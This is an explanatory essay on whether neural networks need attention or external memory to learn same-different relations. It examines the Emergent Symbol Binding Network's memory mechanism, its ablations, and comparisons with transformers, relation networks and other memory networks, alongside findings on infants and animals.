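# Whether neural networks need attention or external memory to learn the relations same and different

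## The tasks, and what it would mean for a mechanism to be required

Same and different are among the simplest relations between two things. In a same-different task, a person, an animal or a computer program receives two items and reports whether they are identical. Adults can do this with items they have never met before, because the rule concerns how the items relate, not what they are. Psychologists therefore use the task, and harder versions of it, to test abstract relational reasoning.

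Artificial neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting numerical weights, have a mixed record on such tasks. In *Emergent Symbols Through Binding in External Memory*, Webb, Sinha and Cohen (2020) introduced the Emergent Symbol Binding Network (ESBN), a network with separate memory. It passed tests that several other designs failed, including the transformer, the attention-based architecture behind current language models. Webb and colleagues concluded that human-like abstraction needs variable binding, the linking of an abstract role such as "first item" to whatever item currently fills it. Whether a network needs external memory for this, or attention, or neither, depends a good deal on what counts as having learned "same" and on what "needs" means.

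A network can answer every training problem correctly without having learned sameness. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to reduce its errors on problems with known answers. In the experiments of Webb and colleagues, each item is a picture of one character, 32 by 32 pixels. The first part of the network, the encoder, turns each picture into an embedding, a list of 128 numbers, and the rest of the network receives only the embeddings. Because the same encoder handles every picture, identical pictures yield identical embeddings. The embeddings therefore contain the information the rule needs from the start, but nothing in the training requires the network to use it.

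Suppose the training characters are just O and T. There are then four possible problems: OO and TT, which are "same", and OT and TO, which are "different". A network that has learned the rule "same if both are round or neither is" gets all four right. If it is then given C and S, which are both round, it will wrongly output "same".

The relevant score therefore comes from an out-of-distribution test, in which the items differ systematically from those in training but the rule is the same. Webb and colleagues took 100 characters, kept *m* of them out of training and tested only on those *m*. They set *m* at 0, 50, 85 and 95, and for the same-different task also at 98. One of the networks they compared was the LSTM (long short-term memory), a standard design that reads items one after another. When *m* was 0, the test used new pairings of familiar characters, and the LSTM scored 100%. It scored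 69% with 95 characters held out and 55% with 98 held out, where chance is 50%.

Held-out characters are new to the network, but they are drawn in the same format as the training characters. A harder test also changes how the images look. Puebla and Bowers (2024), in *Visual Reasoning in Object-Centric Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks on one set of outline shapes and tested them on 13 other sets that followed the same rule but looked different, with filled shapes or thicker lines, for instance. A network that passes a test with held-out characters could well fail this harder one.

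### The four tasks

Webb and colleagues used four tasks, and much of the later work uses them too. In the same-different task, described earlier, the answer is "same" for two stars and "different" for a star and a moon.

In relational match-to-sample (RMTS), the network has to compare relations as well as objects. It receives a source pair and two target pairs, and has to pick the target pair with the same relation as the source. If the source is two stars, and the targets are a pair of moons and a sun paired with a heart, the right choice is the moons. The items in the correct target don't need to resemble those in the source.

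The distribution-of-three task comes from Raven's Progressive Matrices, a widely used intelligence test in which people complete an array of figures. The first row might contain a triangle, a square and a circle. The second row then contains a circle, a triangle and a blank, and the network must choose the square from four options. Order within a row does not matter, so the network only has to find the figure from the first row that is missing from the second.

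In the identity rules task, the first row follows one of three patterns (ABA, ABB or AAA), and the network must complete the second row with the same pattern. If the first row is star, moon, star and the second begins sun, heart, the answer is sun.

| Task | Pictures per problem | Possible answers | Training problems with the most characters held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-different | 2 | 2 | 4 (98 held out) |
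| RMTS | 6 | 2 | 480 (95 held out) |
| Distribution-of-three | 9 | 4 | 360 (95 held out) |
| Identity rules | 9 | 4 | 8,640 (95 held out) |

A network can solve all four tasks by working out which items are identical, although the last two require combining several comparisons. The network also receives each item as a separate picture, so it doesn't have to separate the items itself, as it would in a real scene.

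*Comparing machines and humans on a visual categorization test* (Fleuret, Li and colleagues, 2011) introduced the Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test (SVRT), a set of 23 problems in which the solver sorts images of randomly generated outlines into two categories according to an unstated rule. In problem 1, the rule is whether two shapes in the image are identical. People who worked out a rule needed about six examples on average, whereas a standard learning program of the time still misclassified more than a quarter of the images on six of the problems after training on 10,000 examples.

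### What infants, children and animals do

The identity rules task comes from a 1999 experiment on infants. Gary Marcus and colleagues played 7-month-olds two minutes of syllable triplets such as "ga ti ga" or "ga ti ti", then triplets of new syllables that either kept the pattern or broke it. Fifteen of the 16 infants in the first experiment listened longer to the triplets that broke it. Marcus took the result as evidence that infants learn rules over variables, and argued that a common type of plain neural network could not learn such rules. Webb and colleagues also contrast the infants' success with the failures of networks.

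That contrast has not replicated well. *Robustness of the rule-learning effect in 7-month-old infants* (Geambașu, Spit and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment in four laboratories with 96 infants and the original recordings, and found no difference in looking time. *ManyBabies 3* (Visser, Geambașu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 650 infants between 5 and 12 months old from 30 laboratories. It also found no effect, and its data favoured no effect over some effect by a factor of about 30. An earlier meta-analysis of 91 studies had found a small positive effect on average, but meta-analyses tend to give larger effects than preregistered studies across many laboratories, so the new result deserves more weight. The task is still a good test for a network, but the evidence no longer supports the claim that babies pass it.

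Evidence from older children and from animals is firmer, and it concerns same and different directly. The psychologist David Premack distinguished three tasks that all seem to test sameness but differ greatly in difficulty. *Learning same and different relations* (Gentner, Shao and colleagues, 2021) reviews who passes them. In plain match-to-sample, the subject sees A and must choose A over B. Honeybees, pigeons, macaques and 10-month-old human infants can do this. Same-different is harder, and both pigeons and two-year-old children fail it when each display has only two items. Relational match-to-sample (RMTS) is harder again. Rhesus macaques that had mastered same-different remained at chance on RMTS after more than 10,000 trials. Gentner and colleagues report success in children from about age four, while *Population differences in performance on Relational Match to Sample (RMTS)* (Kroupin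 and Carey, 2021) puts spontaneous success at about five.

Premack's essay *Sameness Versus Difference From Physical Similarity to Analogy* gives a mechanical explanation of why RMTS is so much harder. One can establish that two objects are alike by mentally laying one on top of the other, but this does not work for seeing that AA matches BB, because the two pairs do not coincide anywhere. Seeing that match requires labeling each pair "same" or "different" and then comparing the labels, or finding another route. Puebla and Bowers conclude that, at least in principle, a machine needs registers for RMTS, to hold the relations temporarily while it compares them. Of the four tasks, RMTS therefore gives the strongest prior reason to expect that some kind of memory is needed.

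Premack also considered same-different a weak test. In his view, an animal that transfers its "same" response to new pairs has shown only that it reacts to physical similarity between objects, and the proper test is whether it can match one relation to another. The objection also applies to networks, because one with a built-in operation for measuring how similar two embeddings are may pass the same-different task using that operation alone.

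Webb and colleagues overstated the case when they wrote that RMTS with novel items appears to be a uniquely human ability once one removes a shortcut available in large arrays. Kroupin and Carey describe crows and parrots that chose the correct pair on 78% of RMTS trials in their first test session, although the reward on those trials did not depend on their choice. The birds had trained extensively on plain matching tasks, and the test also included easier trials in which the correct pair also shared its objects with the sample. Some monkeys and apes have also succeeded after long training, though usually only a minority of the animals.

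### Attention and memory

In this literature, "attention" refers to at least three operations, so a claim that a network needs attention or can work without it means little unless the reader knows which operation is meant.

Self-attention is the operation at the heart of the transformer. It starts from embeddings that already exist, one per item. From each embedding zᵢ the network computes three further vectors by learned linear maps: a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. It then takes the dot product of qᵢ with every key, which is a large number when the two vectors point the same way, and converts these scores into positive weights that sum to one:

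wᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ · kₗ)

(Transformers also divide the dot products by a constant first.) The updated embedding for item *i* is the weighted sum Σⱼ wᵢⱼvⱼ. So attention does compare items, but it uses the scores only to set the weights, and the output is a blend of the items' own features.

Spatial attention instead selects parts of an image for processing. Models that deal with several objects usually use it to give each object its own embedding. Puebla and Bowers tested several versions. One model moves a small window, or glimpse, over the image. Another uses "slots", vectors that compete to account for regions of the image. The slot method also uses queries, keys and values, so its arithmetic is much like that of self-attention, but its purpose is to locate the objects, which is unnecessary when each character comes in its own image. A model may therefore need spatial attention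 for SVRT but not for the tasks of Webb and colleagues.

In content-based lookup, a network reads from memory by comparing a vector with every stored entry, turning the similarities into weights, and retrieving a weighted sum of what is stored. This again closely resembles self-attention, and the ESBN reads its memory this way. The ESBN is therefore a network without attention only if "attention" means the transformer's layer rather than the underlying computation.

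Hidden states and external memory also need to be distinguished. A recurrent network such as the LSTM processes items in sequence and updates a hidden state, a vector of fixed size, at every step. In the comparison by Webb and colleagues, this vector had 512 numbers. Those numbers must hold whatever the network retains about the first item, even as the second item changes them. An external memory is a separate table that the network writes to and reads from while solving one problem. The Neural Turing Machine, an earlier memory network in the same comparison, had a table of ten rows, while the ESBN adds a new row for each item and doesn't change the old ones. Both kinds of memory differ from the weights, which change during training and stay fixed during a test.

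A network without external memory can still have memory. An LSTM, for example, carries information in its hidden state. A transformer that receives all the items at once hardly needs to store them, since every embedding remains available for comparison until the network produces an answer.

### Three senses of "required"

A mechanism is required in the most basic sense if the network cannot represent the rule without it, meaning that no setting of the weights, however found, would produce the right answers. This is almost never true for a fixed set of items. One hundred characters, for example, make 10,000 ordered pairs, and a large enough network of the simplest kind can store an answer for each.

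A mechanism might instead be required for learning, meaning that suitable weights exist without it but training on the given data does not find them. Whether a mechanism is required in this sense always depends on the amount of data and the training method. Fleuret and colleagues found that their program made steadily fewer errors on SVRT as the number of training examples increased, so a model that fails with 1,000 examples may still succeed with 100,000.

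A mechanism might instead be required for extension, meaning that without it the network learns to answer correctly for the items it trained on but not for new ones. The LSTM above fails only in this sense, because it is perfect on familiar characters and close to guessing on unfamiliar ones.

Webb and colleagues acknowledge that the Neural Turing Machine can in principle implement variable binding, and that whether it will learn to do so on a particular task is a separate matter. They cite a 2019 study by Chen and colleagues in which that architecture generalised to new items after training on a dense sample of the possible items. It did poorly in Webb and colleagues' own experiments, which used far fewer items. "Necessary" in their conclusion can therefore only mean necessary for learning the relations or extending them to new items when training data are scarce.

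*Not-So-CLEVR*, a 2018 study by Kim, Ricci and Serre, found that a type of plain image network had more difficulty learning same-different problems as the images became more varied. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* notes that later papers cited this and related work to claim more broadly that such networks cannot learn same-different relations. That overstates the finding, because difficulty in learning a relation does not show that a network cannot learn it.

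Research on children also shows that failing a task doesn't necessarily mean lacking the capacity for it. Kroupin and Carey gave four-year-olds, who normally fail RMTS, eight trials of matching cards by number or by size, none of which involved matching a relation. Afterwards the children performed above chance on RMTS without feedback. They already had the capacity but had been inclined to match on something else, such as shape. A network that fails may likewise lack only the right inductive bias, which is a built-in or acquired tendency to settle on one rule rather than another when both fit the data.

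A single network that succeeds without a mechanism shows that the mechanism is not required, at least for that task and that amount of data. Even many failures cannot prove that it is required, because an untried design or a better training procedure might have worked.

How to judge each experiment depends on which of these senses it tests, and some test two at once. Holding out more characters makes the test harder, but it also shrinks the training set. In the same-different task, the network trains on 18,810 problems when no characters are held out, on 40 when 95 are, and on 4 when 98 are. If the network fails when this many characters are held out, it could be because it saw too few characters to find the rule, had too few problems to learn from, or cannot apply a rule it has learned to new items. The score alone is not enough to determine which.

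## How the Emergent Symbol Binding Network stores and retrieves

The Emergent Symbol Binding Network (ESBN) trained on only four same-different problems when 98 of the 100 characters were held out. It then answered every test problem correctly in all ten of the training runs that Webb and colleagues averaged. Four problems can't teach a network much about what characters look like. The ESBN succeeded because the part that decides on the answer is designed to learn only from how well the images match one another.

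The ESBN consists of two streams that meet only in an external memory. In one stream, the encoder produces the image embeddings. In the other, a controller, an LSTM with 512 hidden units, keeps track of the problem and produces the answer. The memory is a table in which each row pairs a vector from the controller, which Webb and colleagues call a key, with the embedding of one image, which they call a value. The controller never receives an image embedding. It receives from the memory only a blend of keys that it wrote earlier in the same problem and a number for how good the match was.

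### One step of the algorithm

The network takes the images of a problem one at a time. It starts with an empty memory, and the controller's hidden state and input both start at zero. At step *t* the following happens:

1. The encoder turns the image into its embedding zₜ.
2. The controller updates its hidden state from hₜ₋₁ to hₜ, using rₜ₋₁, the vector that the memory returned at the previous step. From hₜ it computes a new key kₜ, which has 256 numbers, and a gate gₜ, a single number between 0 and 1.
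3. The network takes the dot product of zₜ with every embedding already in memory, which gives one score per row, sᵢ = zᵢ · zₜ. A softmax, the conversion that self-attention also uses, turns the scores into weights: wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ).
4. The network also turns each score into a confidence value between 0 and 1: cᵢ = σ(γsᵢ + β), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). The gain γ and the bias β are two learned numbers, which start at 1 and 0.
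5. The network attaches each confidence value to its key, takes the weighted sum over all rows, and multiplies it by the gate: rₜ = gₜ Σᵢ wᵢ [kᵢ, cᵢ].
6. The pair (kₜ, zₜ) becomes a new row in the memory.

At the first step, the memory holds nothing to compare the image with, so it returns zeros. After the last image, the controller runs once more, because the result of the last comparison has not reached it yet. An output layer then turns the final hidden state into the answer.

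The current embedding serves as the query, as in self-attention, but the network retrieves a blend of vectors generated by the controller rather than a blend of the items' own features. The terms "key" and "value" can be confusing because a later review, *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction* (Webb, Frankland and colleagues, 2023), swaps them to match their use in transformers, so a "key" in the 2021 paper is a "value" in the review.

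The images affect the controller only through the scores sᵢ, so two problems with the same scores give the controller identical inputs at every step and get the same answer. A rule the controller learns from O and T also applies to a star and a moon, provided that the new embeddings match and mismatch to the same degree as the old ones. The controller cannot learn a shortcut such as "same if both are round".

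That protection also prevents the ESBN from learning a rule about a single image, such as "choose the first option if the problem begins with a star", because no score between two images contains that information. Webb and colleagues leave open whether the separation has to be so strict and whether it limits the rules the network can learn. They suggest that a penalty during training might encourage the separation without enforcing it.

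### A worked example

Suppose the network receives the sequence A, B, A, and each embedding has two numbers, A = (2, 0) and B = (0, 2). For simplicity, the gate stays at 1, and the example omits temporal context normalization (TCN), a step used in the experiments to rescale the embeddings before they enter the memory.

| Step | Current embedding | Rows already in memory | Scores | Weights | Key returned |
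|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A = (2, 0) | none | none | none | zeros |
| 2 | B = (0, 2) | k₁ with A | 0 | 1 | k₁ |
| 3 | A = (2, 0) | k₁ with A, k₂ with B | 4 and 0 | 0.98 and 0.02 | 0.98k₁ + 0.02k₂ |

At the third step, the dot product of A with itself is 2 × 2 + 0 × 0 = 4, and its dot product with B is 0. The exponentials are about 54.6 and 1, so the weights are 54.6/55.6 and 1/55.6. The memory returns the key from step one almost unmixed, which indicates to the controller that the current image matches the first.

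If the third image had been B, the memory would have returned k₂. If all three images had been A, both scores would have been 4 and the memory would have returned an equal mix of the two keys. The three patterns of the identity rules task therefore each give a different result at the third step, whatever A and B are.

Different embeddings can produce the same result. If P = (√2, √2) and Q = (√2, −√2), the dot product of P with itself is again 4 and its dot product with Q is again 0. The sequence P, Q, P therefore produces the same weights as A, B, A, and the controller receives exactly the same input. This holds for any two embeddings of length 2 at right angles to each other, in 128 dimensions as well as in two. If both embeddings have some other length, the correct key still gets the larger weight, but the size of that weight changes, from 0.73 at length 1 to over 0.999 at length 3.

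However, the result depends on the angle between A and B. If B were (1.6, 1.2), which also has length 2 but points closer to A, the scores at the third step would be 4 and 3.2, and the correct key would get a weight of only 0.69. Unequal lengths can cause larger errors. If B were (3, 3), the dot product of A with B would be 6, which is larger than that of A with itself, and the memory would return mostly the wrong key. So the ESBN transfers a rule to new characters only if the encoder gives them embeddings that are clearly distinct and similar in length.

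### Two images and the confidence value

The same-different task has only two images, so the memory holds a single row when the second arrives. A softmax over one score is always 1, because it equals exp(s)/exp(s). The memory therefore returns k₁ whether the pair is A, A or A, B. The gate can't distinguish the pairs either, because the controller computes it before the comparison.

Only the confidence value differs between the two cases. With γ = 1 and β = 0, it is σ(4) = 0.98 for A, A and σ(0) = 0.5 for A, B. Training can widen this gap by adjusting γ and β. For example, with γ = 4 and β = −8, the confidence value is 0.9997 for A, A and 0.0003 for A, B, and any score above 2 gives a confidence value above 0.5.

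Without the confidence value, the controller would get the same input for "same" and for "different", so no setting of its weights could represent the rule. Webb and colleagues confirmed this with an ablation, in which they removed the confidence value and retrained the rest of the network. Accuracy on the same-different task fell to 50%, which is chance, regardless of how many characters they held out.

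On the other three tasks, the ablated network ended up as accurate as the original. Webb and colleagues explain that in two of them, distribution-of-three and identity rules, the controller needs information only about which stored image matches best, not about how good the match is. They compare this difference to psychologists' distinction between recollection (retrieving a specific memory) and familiarity (the sense of having met something before).

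RMTS does depend on how good a match is, and the ablated network trained much more slowly on that task, but it still reached 96% with 95 characters held out, compared with 95% for the full network. From the third image onward, the memory contains more than one row, so the proportions in which the keys are retrieved give some information about the strength of each match. For example, any later image gives the keys of the two source images equal weight if those images are identical, and usually different weights if they are not.

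Webb and colleagues used the same effect to replace the confidence value altogether. They gave the memory one learned row before the first image arrived, a key k₀ with an embedding v₀, both set to zero at the start of training. In the worked example, with v₀ = (0, 0), the second image of the pair A, A has a score of 0 with the default row and 4 with the first image, so mostly k₁ comes back. The second image of the pair A, B scores 0 with both, so k₀ and k₁ come back in equal parts. With this change the network again scored 100% on same-different, however many characters they held out, and trained as quickly on RMTS as the original. The ESBN thus has no need of the confidence value as such, but it does need some signal that varies with the strength of the match. (A learned row also gives every image something fixed to compare with, so it could let a little information about individual images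 through to the controller. If it did so here, it did no harm.)

On the same-different task, the trained ESBN in effect takes the dot product of two embeddings and applies a learned threshold. The memory only keeps the first embedding until the second arrives. This simplicity makes it less surprising that four training problems were enough. It also means that Premack's objection to the task applies fully to the ESBN.

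### How much the encoder has to learn

If the controller only ever uses match scores, the encoder may not have to learn anything either, as long as it produces distinct outputs for different characters. Webb and colleagues tested this by replacing the original encoder, a convolutional network, with two others. Convolutional networks are a standard design for images and apply the same small filters across the whole image, which itself helps with recognising new shapes. The first replacement was a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with three trained layers and no such filters. The second was a random projection, a single layer with fixed random weights that mapped the pixels to 128 numbers and set the negative ones to zero.

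The following table gives test accuracy in percent with 95 characters held out, for the full network and for the variants with one component changed.

| Task | Full ESBN | No confidence value | MLP encoder | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-different | 100.0 | 49.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| RMTS | 95.0 | 96.0 | 97.2 | 93.8 |
| Distribution-of-three | 99.7 | 99.8 | 95.9 | 100.0 |
| Identity rules | 99.2 | 99.2 | 95.5 | 100.0 |

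On the distribution-of-three and identity rules tasks, the random encoder did slightly better than the trained ones, scoring 100% however many characters Webb and colleagues held out. Training can fit an encoder to the few characters in the training set at the expense of all others, and a random encoder avoids this. Across all tasks and conditions, the differences between the encoders were not statistically significant. The transformer, by contrast, did significantly worse with the random encoder than with the convolutional one.

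This result rules out good learned visual features as the reason the ESBN succeeds. A random projection is enough because every copy of a character in these tasks is identical, pixel for pixel. If one copy were shifted a few pixels to the left, its embedding would change, and an untrained encoder could not learn to ignore the shift. The experiments did not test shifted copies because each character had only one fixed image.

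### What the keys represent

The word "symbol" in the network's name refers to the keys. A symbol here is a token that can stand for anything, like *x* in algebra, and whose form doesn't depend on what it currently stands for. Webb and colleagues expected the controller to learn such keys. To check, they examined one network trained on the distribution-of-three task with 95 characters held out. They collected all the keys it wrote and retrieved on training and test problems, and plotted them along the two directions in which they varied most.

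The network receives the first row of the puzzle in the first three steps, and the keys from these steps formed tight clusters, one per step. The clusters from training and test problems coincided completely for the first two steps and almost completely for the third. Keys from later steps were more spread out but remained separate from the first three clusters. When a character from the first row appeared a second time, the memory returned a key close to the one written at its first appearance, including for the unseen characters. Webb and colleagues interpret the three clusters as representing "first image", "second image" and "third image".

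Some of this overlap follows from the algorithm and would appear in any ESBN, trained or not. The controller computes the key for an image before it receives the result of comparing that image with earlier ones. Its input is zero at the first two steps because no comparison result is available yet, so the keys k₁ and k₂ are the same two vectors in every problem. The third key can depend on the images only through the confidence value from step two, which shouldn't vary much because the first three images in this task always differ. The successful retrieval is more informative, because it could have failed if the encoder had given two unseen characters similar embeddings.

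Daigavane, Khurana and colleagues (2022) independently repeated the analysis in an ICLR Blog Track post, *Symbolic Binding in Neural Networks through Factorized Memory Systems*. They trained ESBNs on five characters for each of the four tasks and followed the written keys through the first 100 training steps. The keys appeared to be independent of the image being encoded. In the same-different task, the network learned to separate the key for the first image from the key for the second. The network has to learn this separation through training, but with only two images, the keys' independence from the images follows from the original algorithm.

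The keys are symbols in a modest sense. Each marks a place in the sequence, the same key serves for any image in that place, and the controller can use it without information about what the image looks like. The network learned usable keys because they reduced its errors, without being programmed to represent positions. But these experiments don't show the network combining keys into larger expressions, as algebra and programming languages do with their symbols.

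### Pointers in earlier models

Computer programs achieve this separation between a name and its content through indirection. A variable contains a pointer, the address of a location in memory, which the program follows to find the current value. Cognitive scientists similarly distinguish roles from fillers. In "I am a human", the filler "I" occupies the role of subject. Webb and colleagues define indirection more loosely, as binding two representations so that one can be used to retrieve the other. They describe variable binding as indirection between an abstract variable and its value.

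An earlier model, which shares one author with the Emergent Symbol Binding Network, used indirection to process sentences. Kriete, Noelle and colleagues (2013), in *Indirection and symbol-like processing in the prefrontal cortex and basal ganglia*, simulated two brain regions involved in working memory. Their model stores words in "stripes", small patches of simulated prefrontal neurons. When it processes "Bob ate steak", one stripe might store "ate", while another stripe, for the verb role, stores only the first stripe's address. When asked for the verb, the model looks up that address and outputs the word stored there.

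Kriete and colleagues used ten words in three roles, which make 1,000 possible sentences, and trained on 200 of them. In their hardest test, two of the words had never appeared as the patient, the role that "steak" has in the example. Of the four networks they compared, only the one with indirection handled those words in that role. Two of the other three were versions of the same model without pointers. The networks had seen these words in other roles, though, so the test was easier in one respect than the ESBN's, which uses entirely new characters. Kriete and colleagues also note that their pointers can refer only to locations the network has used before and cannot be nested to arbitrary depth, so they fall short of symbols in the full sense.

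The ESBN first appeared, with a slightly different design, in *A Memory-Augmented Neural Network Model of Abstract Rule Learning* (Sinha, Webb and Cohen, 2020), which tested it only on the distribution-of-three task. As in the later version, an image could retrieve a key from memory. The controller could also produce a key to retrieve a stored embedding, which a decoder turned back into an image, so the network could draw the missing figure as well as pick it from four options. This version had no confidence value and, judging by the later ablation, didn't need one for this task.

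Sinha and colleagues ran the test in two ways. In the first, they pretrained the encoder and decoder on all 100 characters, so the held-out characters were new only to the rest of the network. The ESBN then drew the missing figure almost perfectly even after training on three characters, which make 36 problems. In the second, they trained everything together from scratch. Choosing among options still worked nearly perfectly for unseen characters, but every network they tried failed to draw them, presumably because the decoder had never learned to.

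The 2021 version of the ESBN dropped the route from key to image, so it only goes from an image to its key. This limits how much indirection it performs, because retrieving content from its name is what programmers call dereferencing, or following a pointer. The model doesn't need to produce an image, since its output is "same", "different" or the number of an option. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, report evidence for both directions in Llama3-70B, a transformer language model with no purpose-built memory of this type. Given sequences that follow the pattern ABA or ABB, some of its early attention heads convert words into abstract variables, and some later ones retrieve the word that belongs to the predicted variable.

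Tables with keys and values existed before the ESBN. Webb and colleagues name the Differentiable Neural Dictionary, from 2017, as the closest relative of their memory. They claim that their design is new in giving the controller access to perceptual input only through the memory.

### The comparison with the hippocampus

Sinha and colleagues and Webb and colleagues both relate the ESBN's memory to the hippocampus, which is central to episodic memory, the memory for particular events. Sinha and colleagues reject working memory as a full account, even though the network keeps its bindings for only one problem, because the ESBN never erases or rewrites a row. Theories of working memory often assume temporary bindings, for example between groups of neurons that fire in synchrony until the binding ends, but the ESBN has no means of unbinding. It is closer to the proposal that the hippocampus makes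 lasting connections between two neural populations, and that the difficulty is finding the right memory later, not having room for it.

There is some anatomical support for separating abstract structure from sensory content. According to a 2023 review by Webb and colleagues, many findings suggest that the brain represents abstract structure in the parietal cortex and concrete things, such as people or places, in the temporal cortex. The hippocampus could quickly bind the two, as it seems to do in models of how animals learn maps of their surroundings. One such model, the Tolman-Eichenbaum machine, also has separate streams for structure and sensory content, and Sinha and colleagues call their own approach conceptually similar to it.

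The details don't match exactly, though. Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025), in *Key-value memory in the brain*, propose that the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, stores only the addresses and that the neocortex stores the contents. They also note that the Tolman-Eichenbaum machine combines structure and sensory input into one representation that serves as both key and value, whereas the ESBN keeps keys and values in separate columns.

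Studies of patients provide more direct evidence against the hippocampal account. Webb and colleagues concede in the review that some studies suggest damage to the hippocampus leaves abstract reasoning intact, while damage to the prefrontal cortex often impairs it severely. This fits the earlier model by Kriete and colleagues better, although the prefrontal cortex might represent the abstract structure without doing the binding. The ESBN experiments include no brain data to settle the question, so the hippocampus is best seen as an inspiration for the design.

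### What the design can show about necessity

The ESBN's success only weakly supports Webb and colleagues' conclusion that variable binding is necessary, because the network differs from an ordinary LSTM in several ways. It has an external memory, compares images by dot product, keeps keys separate from embeddings, and hides the embeddings from the controller. Any of these differences, or some combination, might account for the result. The ablations in the 2021 paper do not separate them, because removing the confidence value or swapping the encoder leaves all four in place, and no version of the ESBN removes the memory or gives the controller direct access to the embeddings.

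The group has changed its explanation accordingly. In 2020, Sinha and colleagues concluded that future attempts at problems like Raven's matrices should include external memory. In the 2023 review, Webb and colleagues instead attribute the network's generalisation to isolating the controller from perceptual content. They note that other networks with external memory lack this isolation and generalise less well, and that a network can isolate its controller without external memory. On this view, variable binding through a memory table is one way to ensure that only relations between items reach the part of the network that makes the decision.

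More recent work also weakens the case for building the mechanism into the network. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, found that symbol-like mechanisms developed in modified transformers and even in plain MLPs, and that the diversity of the training data mattered more than the architecture. But with only 200 training examples, their transformers showed almost no sign of such mechanisms and failed to generalise, so a built-in bias like the ESBN's may still help when data are scarce.

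## The comparison with transformers, relation networks and other memory networks

Webb and colleagues trained six other designs on the same four tasks as the ESBN. All seven received a sequence of embeddings from an encoder of the same design, and differed only in how they turned those embeddings into an answer.

Webb and colleagues trained ten networks of each design for every task and every number of held-out characters, and averaged their test scores. Each run began with new random weights, including those of the encoder, and a newly generated set of problems. Training sets had at most 10,000 problems, except in the same-different task with no characters held out. In the other three tasks, 10,000 is a tiny fraction of the billions of problems possible with 100 characters.

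Using pictures also makes the test fairer. A simpler input would be a list of 100 numbers, with a 1 in the character's own position and 0 everywhere else. Sinha and colleagues point out that the input weights for held-out characters would then never be trained, so a network could fail for a trivial reason. Pictures all use the same pixels, so training on a few characters adjusts most of the weights needed for the others.

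### How each rival uses the embeddings

The LSTM can remember the first image only in its hidden state, and it has no built-in operation for comparing that image with the second. It has to learn the comparison through its weights, and the result may work only for the characters in the training set.

The Neural Turing Machine adds a memory table to an LSTM, but its controller receives every image embedding directly, along with whatever it last read from the table. To read, it produces a lookup vector and compares this with each row by cosine similarity, the dot product divided by the lengths of the two vectors. A softmax turns the similarities into weights w(i). The controller can then mix these weights with those of the previous step, shift them to a neighbouring row, and sharpen them. The vector it reads is

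r = Σᵢ w(i) M(i)

where M(i) is row *i* of the table. To write, the controller produces an erase vector e and an add vector a, and changes each row according to

M(i) ← M(i) ⊙ (1 − w(i)e) + w(i)a

where ⊙ means multiplying number by number. To use this machinery as the ESBN uses its memory, the network has to learn to store a faithful copy of the first image, to produce a lookup vector from the second that matches it, and to interpret what comes back. The controller also receives only the retrieved vector, not the match score.

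Metalearned Neural Memory replaces the table with a small neural network. Its LSTM controller reads by passing a vector through this network, and writes by changing the network's weights so that a given input produces a given output. These weights therefore change while the model solves a problem, unlike those of the other designs. Here too, the controller works directly with the image embeddings.

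The relation network has no memory and no attention. Santoro, Raposo and colleagues (2017), in *A simple neural network module for relational reasoning*, defined it by the formula

RN = f(Σᵢ,ⱼ g(zᵢ, zⱼ))

where *f* and *g* are both MLPs. The small network *g* takes two embeddings at a time and produces a vector that describes how they relate. The model applies *g* to every pair, adds up the results, and passes the sum to *f*, which produces the answer. In the version that Webb and colleagues used, the pairs include both orders and each image paired with itself, so there are 4 pairs in a same-different problem and 81 in a problem with nine images. Because a sum ignores order, they also attached a number to each embedding to mark its position.

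Santoro and colleagues argue that using one function, *g*, for all pairs of objects requires less training data, because a plain MLP that receives all the objects at once would have to learn the same comparison separately for each pair of positions. Their relation network answered 95.5% of questions correctly on CLEVR, a set of questions about pictures of simple 3D objects. The best model they cite from when the dataset was published scored 68.5%, and people scored 92.6%. But *g* receives the full embeddings, so even though it is shared across positions, it can still treat characters differently, for example by learning that two round characters are "same".

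The transformer had a single layer with eight attention heads, which are eight sets of queries, keys and values working in parallel. It received all the embeddings at once, with a signal added to mark their order. After self-attention, an MLP processed each updated embedding, and a second MLP produced the answer from the average of the results. Webb and colleagues also tried transformers with two and three layers, but these generalised less well. All of these networks were far smaller than current language models and were trained only on the task itself.

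PrediNet, which Shanahan and colleagues introduced in 2019, combines attention with an explicit comparison. Each of its 32 heads forms two queries from the whole sequence and uses them to make two weighted averages of the embeddings, E₁ and E₂. It then subtracts one from the other and maps the result to 16 numbers:

D = (E₁ − E₂)W

where W is a learned matrix. For two images, a little algebra shows how close this comes to a same-different detector. If the first query gives weights p and 1 − p to the two images and the second gives q and 1 − q, then E₁ − E₂ = (p − q)(z₁ − z₂). Identical images give zero whatever the weights are, apart from a contribution from the position marker. Different images give a multiple of the difference between them, unless the two queries happen to weight them equally.

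### Scores with the most characters held out

The table shows test accuracy in percent. All the networks used temporal context normalization (TCN), except PrediNet on the same-different task, where Webb and colleagues plotted the version without TCN because it did better.

| Network | Same-different, *m* = 95 | Same-different, *m* = 98 | RMTS, *m* = 95 | Distribution-of-three, *m* = 95 | Identity rules, *m* = 95 |
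|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESBN | 100.0 | 100.0 | 95.0 | 99.7 | 99.2 |
| Transformer | 100.0 | 72.3 | 79.8 | 32.1 | 67.1 |
| Relation network | 99.9 | 66.8 | 79.6 | 26.5 | 41.4 |
| PrediNet | 90.0 | 68.5 | 68.4 | 27.8 | 59.9 |
| Neural Turing Machine | 66.7 | 53.3 | 80.1 | 34.0 | 64.9 |
| Metalearned Neural Memory | 72.0 | 52.3 | 50.0 | 32.2 | 61.5 |
| LSTM | 69.4 | 54.8 | 60.7 | 34.8 | 62.5 |
| Chance | 50 | 50 | 50 | 25 | 25 |

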